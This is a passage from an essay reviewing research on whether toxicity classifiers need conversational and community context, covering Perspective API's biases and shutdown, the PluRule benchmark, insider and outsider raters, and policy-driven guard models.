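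Other researchers have measured gains from context. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* lists three studies from 2017 to 2023 in which article titles, usernames or earlier comments raised F1 by 2 to 6 points. Xenos and colleagues suggest that the benefit is often hard to see because few posts depend on context, and averaging over all posts hides the improvement on those few. In their tests, adding the parent post reduced Perspective's errors only on posts whose toxicity score had shifted by at least 0.2 when raters saw the context. They also trained a model to predict from the post alone whether context would matter. Its AUC was 0.80, good enough to suggest to moderators when the parent is worth reading.

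Results also depend on how the program receives the thread. Anuchitanukul and colleagues got better results with networks that process the earlier messages and the comment separately than with the usual method of joining them into one text.

### The name of the forum

All of this concerns conversational context, but Castelle's examples from Stack Overflow depend at least as much on community context. Kurrek, Saleem and Ruths (2022) came closest to supplying it in *Enriching Abusive Language Detection with Community Context*. They used about 40,000 comments from Reddit, a site made up of separately run forums called subreddits. Every comment contained a slur, and about half used it to demean. In the rest, people had reclaimed the slur, were discussing it, or meant something else by it, as on a forum for Honda owners where a slur for transgender people is short for "transmission".

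Adding the subreddit's name to the comment raised BERT's accuracy from 88.6 to 89.3 percent. The effect was larger for reclaimed slurs, which BERT wrongly classified as derogatory 47.2 percent of the time without the name and 39.6 percent with it. The data included only 553 reclaimed slurs, so the improvement amounts to about 42 comments. Over the whole set, adding the name corrected 1,364 errors and introduced 1,067.

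A forum's name gives a classifier only limited information about the forum's norms. Kurrek and colleagues split each subreddit's comments between the training and test data, so BERT could learn that slurs are usually hostile in one subreddit and friendly in another. That pattern is useful, but a newcomer would learn it quickly, and it isn't enough to identify which remarks regular members would take as a put-down.

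### Language models with threads, rules and precedents

A large language model can read a whole thread and a page of rules without special training, which removes some of the technical obstacles of 2020. However, *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations* (2026) reports that most systems still classify isolated comments.

Kachwala, Truong and colleagues (2026) built *PluRule*, the largest benchmark of community rules. They collected 13,371 cases from 1,989 subreddits in which a moderator replied to a comment to say that it broke a rule, and paired each comment with one from the same discussion that drew no such reply. A model gets the subreddit's description and full list of rules, and must choose the broken rule or answer that no rule was broken. Always answering that no rule was broken scores 50 percent.

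OpenAI's GPT-5.2, set to reason at length, scored 55.0 percent when given only the comment and the rules. The score rose to 56.2 percent with the preceding discussion, 57.3 with the original post, and 57.7 with labels showing which user wrote what. Images did not improve the score. The smaller open models stayed near or below 50 percent. Models did best on rules about civility (69 percent) and self-promotion (63 percent), and fell below the baseline on rules about relevance (44 percent) and low-effort comments (43 percent). *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025) reports the same weakness with rules specific to one forum.

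These scores probably understate what GPT-5.2 can do. In one example, a user on the Santa Monica forum tells another that they "must work for Dell" and calls a businessman an "a-hole". The moderator cited the rule against calling people paid shills. GPT-5.2 chose the rule about respecting others, which was scored as an error even though the comment seems to break that rule too. Kachwala and colleagues also left out comments that moderators had removed, which presumably included much of the most obvious abuse. And a comment may lack a moderator's reply only because no moderator read it. But none of this explains why adding the thread helps so little. Since every model received the rules, we can't tell from the benchmark how much the rules help.

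Identifying which rule a comment broke is much easier for a model once it is told that the comment broke one. In *MoMoE* (2025), researchers told GPT-4o that moderators had removed a comment and asked which rule it had violated. Its answers were correct for 87 percent of 140 comments, as judged by the researchers rather than the moderators. Deciding whether a comment breaks a rule at all seems to be the hard part, and forums' written rules rarely settle it.

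Past moderation decisions might also help classifiers. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) describes a test on the PluRule data in which researchers looked up the five most similar past comments from the same subreddit and offered the model only the rules that those cases supported. The score of one model, Jev-compact, rose from 53.6 to 58.2 percent, slightly above GPT-5.2's best. The gain came entirely from harmless comments, where its accuracy rose from 63.2 to 87.6 percent. On comments that did break a rule, its accuracy fell from 43.9 to 28.7 percent. The past cases made the model more lenient, which is useful on a forum where most comments are harmless, but they didn't help it identify what moderators had objected to.

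Classifiers can also be trained on such decisions. In *Asking for It*, Samory, Pamfile and colleagues (2026) trained small models on comments paired with forum rules from Reddit and Lemmy, a similar site. The models outperformed earlier systems and also worked on communities and rules that were not in the training data, so some of what moderators do evidently carries over from one forum to another.

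### Context as an input, or as part of what is measured

All these experiments assume that a comment has a correct label and that context helps to find it. Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi reject that assumption in their position paper *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events* (2025, revised 2026). They write the ordinary classifier as y = f(x), where x is the text and y its toxicity, and a context-aware classifier as y = f(x, C), where C is the context. They argue that adding C may improve predictions, but that y is still a property of the text.

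The Contextual Stress Framework treats toxicity as a property of an event, (x, C, a), in which an audience a interprets the text x in the context C. The event is toxic if the audience perceives a violation of the relevant norms and feels stress as a result. The framework scores the perceived violation, ν, and the stress, σ, from 0 to 1 and combines them with a function g(ν, σ), such as their product, which must be zero whenever either score is zero. For a group, it takes a weighted average over the members. The same text can therefore have different toxicity values for different audiences, all of them correct.

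Berezin and colleagues illustrate this with a person who sends a foul insult in Chinese to somebody who can't read Chinese. The recipient perceives no violation and feels no stress, so the toxicity is zero, even if the sender is hostile. If a bystander can read the insult, the group's toxicity depends on how much weight the designer gives each person. For example, if the bystander's scores for violation and stress are 0.9 and 0.5, they multiply to 0.45. The group's toxicity is then 0.09 if the recipient has a weight of 0.8 and the bystander 0.2, or 0.225 if the weights are equal. It rises further if the recipient pastes the message into a translation program, even though the message hasn't changed.

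This is coherent as a measure of harm done but awkward as a guide to moderation, because a moderator would want to remove the insult before anyone translates it. Berezin and colleagues reply that measuring toxicity and deciding what to do about it are separate steps, and that a system may estimate how an expected audience would react. But somebody then has to choose the audience, the norms and the weights. The same difficulty arises when a user takes a fair correction as an insult and is upset by it. The event counts as toxic if that user's own sense of the norms is the one that applies.

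In Austin's terms, Berezin and colleagues' framework defines toxicity as a perlocution, an effect on the hearer, and leaves out what the speaker was doing, whereas Castelle wanted to include both. They propose heart rate, hormone levels and the tone of replies as signs of stress, but they report no experiment testing the framework, and they acknowledge that it is hard to show that a particular message caused the stress.

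### Do insiders know better?

Castelle's stronger claim is that recognizing abuse takes long immersion in a community. Some recent studies compare insiders with outsiders, but they define insiders by identity. *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) had members of eight groups, including Muslims, Black Americans and women, rate posts about their own group, and had non-members rate the same posts. Members and non-members disagreed on 27.5 percent of the posts, and non-members more often saw toxicity where members saw none.

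Suvarna and colleagues trained one model on members' labels and another on outsiders' labels. The first was 75.2 percent accurate and the second 72.3 percent, a difference of about 19 posts in a test set of 669. The test used members' labels as the correct answers. The researchers also added surrounding comments to many posts, and the models did worse on those posts. But GPT-4o wrote the comments and the posts came from a machine-generated dataset, so these were not real conversations from any community.

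Members of a group also disagree among themselves. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, asked Black, LGBTQIA+ and women raters about posts containing slurs that their own communities have reclaimed. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was between 0.06 and 0.21, far below the 0.39 among Stack Overflow's employees. The study had only 21 completed sets of ratings, from people recruited through networks for AI researchers, and the posts often didn't make clear who was speaking or why. Even so, it suggests that choosing the right raters isn't enough to get the right labels.

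None of these experiments tests Castelle's claim directly. A woman who rates a stranger's post shares an identity with its target, but she may know nothing about the forum it came from. PluRule uses insiders' decisions as its labels, but Kachwala and colleagues didn't give human outsiders the same test, so nobody knows whether a careful stranger with the rules and the thread would beat GPT-5.2. The closest to a direct test is still Stack Overflow's 2018 exercise, in which employees, moderators and ordinary users saw the same threads and judged them differently. A direct test would show regulars and newcomers the same comments and surrounding messages, and check which group better predicted how the people in the conversation had taken the comments.

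## What does the argument mean for today's content moderation and AI safety filters?

Castelle's 2018 paper is about comments on websites. It doesn't discuss chatbots or the filters that companies now put around language models, so applying its argument to them is an inference. The argument applies more directly to content moderation. Castelle's networks learned from raters' judgements to score stand-alone comments, and so did Google's Perspective, which many websites and AI developers have used to measure toxicity.

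### How Perspective scores a comment

Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched Perspective in 2017. A website sends the service a comment and receives a score from 0 to 1. The score reflects how similar the comment is to comments that people had called toxic, according to Google's launch announcement, *When computers learn to swear*. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make someone leave a discussion. Perspective also gives separate scores for insults, threats, profanity and attacks on a person's identity.

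The definition is partly about an effect on readers, which Austin would call a perlocution, but the program has to predict that effect from the words. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out that Jigsaw's instructions to raters were looser than its definition. The definition requires a toxic comment to be both rude and likely to drive someone away, but raters could label a comment toxic for either reason alone. It is also doubtful that rude comments drive people away, since Hartmann and colleagues cite research showing that people spent less time on social media when toxic posts disappeared from their feeds. Much like Berezin and colleagues, they conclude that toxicity isn't a property of the text alone, because the same comment can repel one reader and draw in another.

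In its 2019 specification, Google describes a Perspective score as a level of confidence in the label, so a comment that scores 0.9 is more likely to be toxic than one that scores 0.6, but not necessarily nastier. Hartmann and colleagues add that Jigsaw adjusted the scores to a dataset in which half the comments were toxic. Suppose that 90 percent of the comments scoring 0.9 in such a dataset are toxic. On a site where only 1 percent of all comments are toxic, about 8 percent of the comments scoring 0.9 would be toxic.

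By 2019, the same specification had fields for conversational and community context. A website could send the article and the parent comment, or a list of earlier messages. It could also identify the community, because communities "may have different norms and rules", and Google hoped to explore building separate models for them. But Google didn't promise in the specification that either kind of context would change a score, and Hartmann and colleagues describe Perspective as a tool that scores isolated text. This fits Castelle's concession that NLP researchers often know about context even when their tools leave it out.

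### German text and the end of the service

Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Bias*, found that Perspective also rates German text as more toxic than the same text in English. They took 10,000 German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines, machine-translated them into English and scored both versions. The median difference in score was 0.085. At the recommended threshold of 0.7, a moderator relying on the scores would remove about ten times as many tweets in German as in English. Over the range of possible thresholds, the median increase was 430 percent, or more than five times as many tweets, although the paper summarizes it as "four times more."

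Nogara and colleagues found almost no difference between the scores for Italian tweets and their English translations, so the gap between German and English probably didn't arise because machine translation toned down the swearing. German scores were also higher than English ones when both versions were translated from Italian tweets. Random summaries of Wikipedia articles showed the same bias. A few exact values made up more than a tenth of the scores for tweets from German-speaking countries, which suggests a technical fault in the model. The bias is a serious problem for anyone moderating a German forum, but it is weak evidence for Castelle's argument, because the English versions had no more context than the German ones.

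Jigsaw is closing Perspective. The service will run until 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw won't help users move to another tool, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw says AI capabilities have evolved and there is less demand for a standalone tool. Some forums have already switched to language models. According to a reply about Perspective on the support site of Discourse, which makes forum software, the company's customers use an AI feature that does the same job and can be adapted to each community.

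This change bears on Zuckerberg's 2018 forecast. He predicted only that AI tools would handle "some of the nuances" in five to ten years, between 2023 and 2028, and language models that take in a whole thread probably do. But GPT-5.2's low score on PluRule shows that they are still far from matching moderators' decisions. Hartmann and colleagues report that platforms have cut moderation staff and loosened their rules since 2024, so the number of posts removed could fall even if the tools improved, which makes it a poor test of the forecast.

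### Whose speech the filters flag

Castelle's paper offers no data on dialect or reclaimed slurs, and it mentions the "taking back" of slurs only in summarizing the debate between Butler and Schwartzman. Later research has found that classifiers treat some groups of speakers worse than others. In Hartmann and colleagues' review of this work, Perspective too often flags African-American English, LGBTQIA+ content and reclaimed slurs, but misses much of the hate directed at marginalized groups. It also tends to flag counterspeech, in which people quote or describe abuse to oppose it.

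USC Viterbi's *Flagged for Being Queer* (2024) reports on Rebecca Dorn's finding that classifiers were more likely to mislabel tweets from non-binary users as toxic. The less represented a gender group was, the higher its tweets scored for toxicity. Dorn and colleagues suspect that the classifiers mislabel language common in queer communities as abuse. A follow-up study, *Harmful speech detection by language models exhibits gender-queer dialect bias*, focuses on reclaimed slurs. It introduces a dataset built from 109 templates in which LGBTQ+ slurs are not derogatory, so a classifier that flags text for the slur alone would mislabel every example.

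These errors don't all have the same cause. Jigsaw's own researchers found early on that Perspective gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". A reader can tell that this sentence is harmless without seeing the rest of the conversation. The program had probably learned to associate the word "gay" with abuse because it appeared in so many abusive comments, and more harmless examples of the word in the training data could correct that. Reclaimed slurs are harder, since the same sentence can be affectionate between friends and an insult from a stranger. Only errors that depend on context in this way support Castelle's claim that the words are not enough to identify abuse.

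The cause of the bias against African-American English is less clear. Raters unfamiliar with the dialect may have misjudged it, which would fit Castelle's criticism of labels from outsiders. But the raters' instructions or the choice of comments could also be responsible. Hartmann and colleagues note that Jigsaw documented too little about its raters and data for anyone outside Jigsaw to find out.

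Castelle does offer the idea of communities of practice. Researchers had already begun to recognize that different online groups have different norms. Castelle wanted them to go further and study groups as people who do things together, where talking is only one of those things. Members of such groups have conflicts as well as shared norms, identities that are more than fixed categories, and their own understanding of what they are doing.

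On this view, a classifier would need to know how the particular people in a conversation use a word with one another, not just that the person posting is gay or Black. Members of the same group disagree about reclaimed slurs, as Chance and colleagues found, and a word that is friendly in one circle may be hostile in another. For Stack Overflow, Castelle suggested starting from the site's public records of questions, answers, votes and favourites, and turning the network of interactions into numbers a program could use. But the site removes flagged comments, so the records lack many of the exchanges that matter most.

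### Does toxicity detection create what it measures?

Gabriella Chronis extends the study of language ideologies in *NLP as language ideology* (2026), arguing that toxicity detection helps create the category it is supposed to measure. Companies describe good online speech as healthy, civil and rational, and toxic speech as unhealthy and emotional. These contrasts define an ideal speaker who calmly exchanges information and arguments. Chronis calls this ideal "referentialist". Castelle uses the word for a belief about how language works, while Chronis emphasizes that people value conveying information more than other uses of language.

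Chronis's evidence comes from a dataset for "detoxification", a task in which a program rewrites a toxic comment to make it acceptable. The rewriting aims to preserve the comment's factual content, but Chronis finds that it neglects what the comment expresses, its style, and what it signals about the speaker's social position. For example, a program might turn "the bloody bus is late again, typical" into "the bus is late again", which keeps the fact but loses the speaker's exasperation and the appeal to other long-suffering passengers.

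The examples support the claim that detoxification favours one use of language over others. They are weaker evidence for Chronis's broader conclusions, that the idea of toxicity may reinforce white male norms and encourage ways of behaving online that are profitable for platforms. To test those conclusions, researchers would have to study how people write after living with such filters. Oh and Downey (2025), in *Does algorithmic content moderation promote democratic discourse?*, raise a related objection to Perspective. They distinguish incivility, which can occur in an angry protest against discrimination that isn't intolerant, from intolerance, which can be expressed in a polite argument for discrimination. The two have different implications for democracy.

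Hartmann and colleagues provide stronger evidence that a classifier can create its own category, although they don't present it as a test of Chronis's theory. They found 223 papers that used Perspective, including 29 that used it to filter language models' training data and 61 that used it to evaluate such models. Researchers also trained classifiers on Perspective's scores and then tested them against Perspective, so copying Perspective's errors would improve a classifier's results. Jigsaw sometimes retrained Perspective without publishing a record of the changes. When other researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49 percent.

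### Speech acts without a speaker

Language models produce words that may have no intention behind them, a problem Castelle didn't have to consider. Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) address it with Austin's terms in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, a Microsoft Research paper. They treat what the system does with its words as the illocution and the resulting harm as the perlocution. The harm they study is the strengthening of social hierarchies, which give some groups more power, status or opportunity than others.

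They define three kinds of act:

- Stereotyping presents the members of a group as alike and makes some trait a mark of belonging to it, as in "Gay men are not very masculine".
- Demeaning disempowers a group by marking it as different, without making the trait a test of membership. Their example is "Obviously bisexuals are messed up".
- Erasure denies differences that matter socially, as in "There is no way that bisexuality is a real thing".

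Corvi and colleagues don't want to attribute intentions to a machine, so they locate meaning in the hearer's "uptake", which is how a person interprets the output. This rules out the personalist ideology. They cite Castelle in an appendix, among the works on linguistic harms that they drew on for their categories, but don't respond there to his reservations about speech-act theory.

Castelle's complaint that the theory neglects indirect speech applies only partly to Corvi and colleagues, because their categories include indirect forms. They class the question "Why are [social group] always whining?" as dehumanizing because it gives adults a childish trait. But they still apply the categories to single sentences, and one of their own examples shows why that is difficult. An earlier dataset treats "Sally is terrible at math" as mild stereotyping. Corvi and colleagues disagree, because the sentence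 doesn't connect Sally's ability with being a woman. They add that it might take further sentences to establish that she is a caricature. If the sentence were a chatbot's answer to "Can women do maths?", the connection would be obvious.

They also give a reason why context might matter less for machines. A gay man can use a reclaimed slur as a joke among friends, but a language model belongs to no group, so they argue that its output can't be an insider's joke. A filter on the model's replies therefore doesn't have to account for whether the speaker belongs to the group the slur targets. It still has to account for the user's request, because a slur may be appropriate in a translation or a history lesson.

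### What a guard model reads

A guard model is a classifier that screens what users send to a language model or what the model replies. Castelle's objections apply differently depending on what the guard model receives, including whether it gets a written policy. As Hartmann and colleagues explain, OpenAI's moderation service sorts text into a fixed set of thirteen categories, while Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma can take a policy along with the text. A service for nurses and a children's game can then use the same model with different rules.

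This partly answers the objection that one definition of abuse can't suit every community. Hartmann and colleagues consider it an improvement, but they warn that whoever writes the policy chooses the definition, and that developers don't keep careful records of how policies change. A policy also contains only written norms. Castelle's idea of communities of practice suggests that many norms exist only in what members do. Consistent with that, models did poorly on PluRule even though they had the forum's full list of rules.

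The other difference is how much of the exchange the guard model reads. Suppose a user writes, "How do I get rid of her for good?" The message is alarming after a complaint about a former wife and harmless after a question about a queen wasp in the loft. A filter that reads only the latest message can't tell these cases apart, however good its policy is. Reading the whole exchange lets it do so, which meets Castelle's objection to removing sentences from their conversations. The company running a chatbot normally has that exchange, so it is better placed to judge a message than a researcher who downloads a file of isolated comments.

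Some of the objections still apply when a guard model reads the whole conversation. The conversation may not show whether the user is a novelist or how the reply will be used. If the people who labelled the training examples saw only single messages, the model may also have learned to give earlier messages too little weight. Hartmann and colleagues propose that a successor to Perspective accept information about the speaker, the target and the earlier messages, and report when that information is missing. They also want scores to reflect how far people agree, so that disputed cases look different from clear ones.

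Google and DeepMind have used Perspective to remove toxic text from the data used to train language models. Hartmann and colleagues argue that this removes a disproportionate amount of African-American English and LGBTQIA+ writing. The resulting models may be worse at understanding and producing the language of those communities. A context-free judgement has a more lasting effect here than on a website. A user can appeal against the removal of a comment, but restoring text to the training data doesn't change a model that has already been trained.

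### The case for judging the text alone

Perspective became popular for good practical reasons. It was free, it responded in about a tenth of a second, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, according to Hartmann and colleagues. At ten seconds per request, reviewing that many by hand would be a full day's work for about 174,000 people. Many requests came from researchers or repeated earlier ones, but most websites still could not have people review comments on anything like that scale. Google said in its launch announcement that many news sites had closed their comment sections because sorting the comments cost too much, so for those sites the alternative to an imperfect classifier was often to have no discussion.

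A program that reads only the text also gives a sentence the same score whoever writes it, which can be an advantage over moderators who vary in patience or have favourites. But this consistency holds only within one language and one version of the model, as the German tweets and the rescored prompts show. And if a slur is friendly from one person and hostile from another, giving both the same score misjudges one of them.

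Moderating in context also creates risks, because a system needs personal data about authors and their targets to judge who is speaking to whom. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that these risks are greatest for the people least able to bear them. A gay user, for example, might reasonably prefer occasionally having a post wrongly flagged to having a moderation system keep a record of users' sexuality.

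Much abuse is explicit, and Castelle concedes that neural networks have the potential to detect offensive language reliably when the offence is in the text itself, as it mostly was in the Wikipedia comments. The harm from the remaining errors depends on how a site uses the score. Jigsaw recommends Perspective for giving feedback to commenters, helping moderators review comments and letting readers hide what they don't want to see. A wrong score does less damage in these uses than when a program deletes comments automatically.

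A site could use a cheap text-only filter first and have a person or a language model read the thread whenever the filter flags a post. That would prevent the removal of many reclaimed slurs and friendly insults at a modest cost. But it would miss a sarcastic "Great argument!" because the first filter wouldn't flag it.
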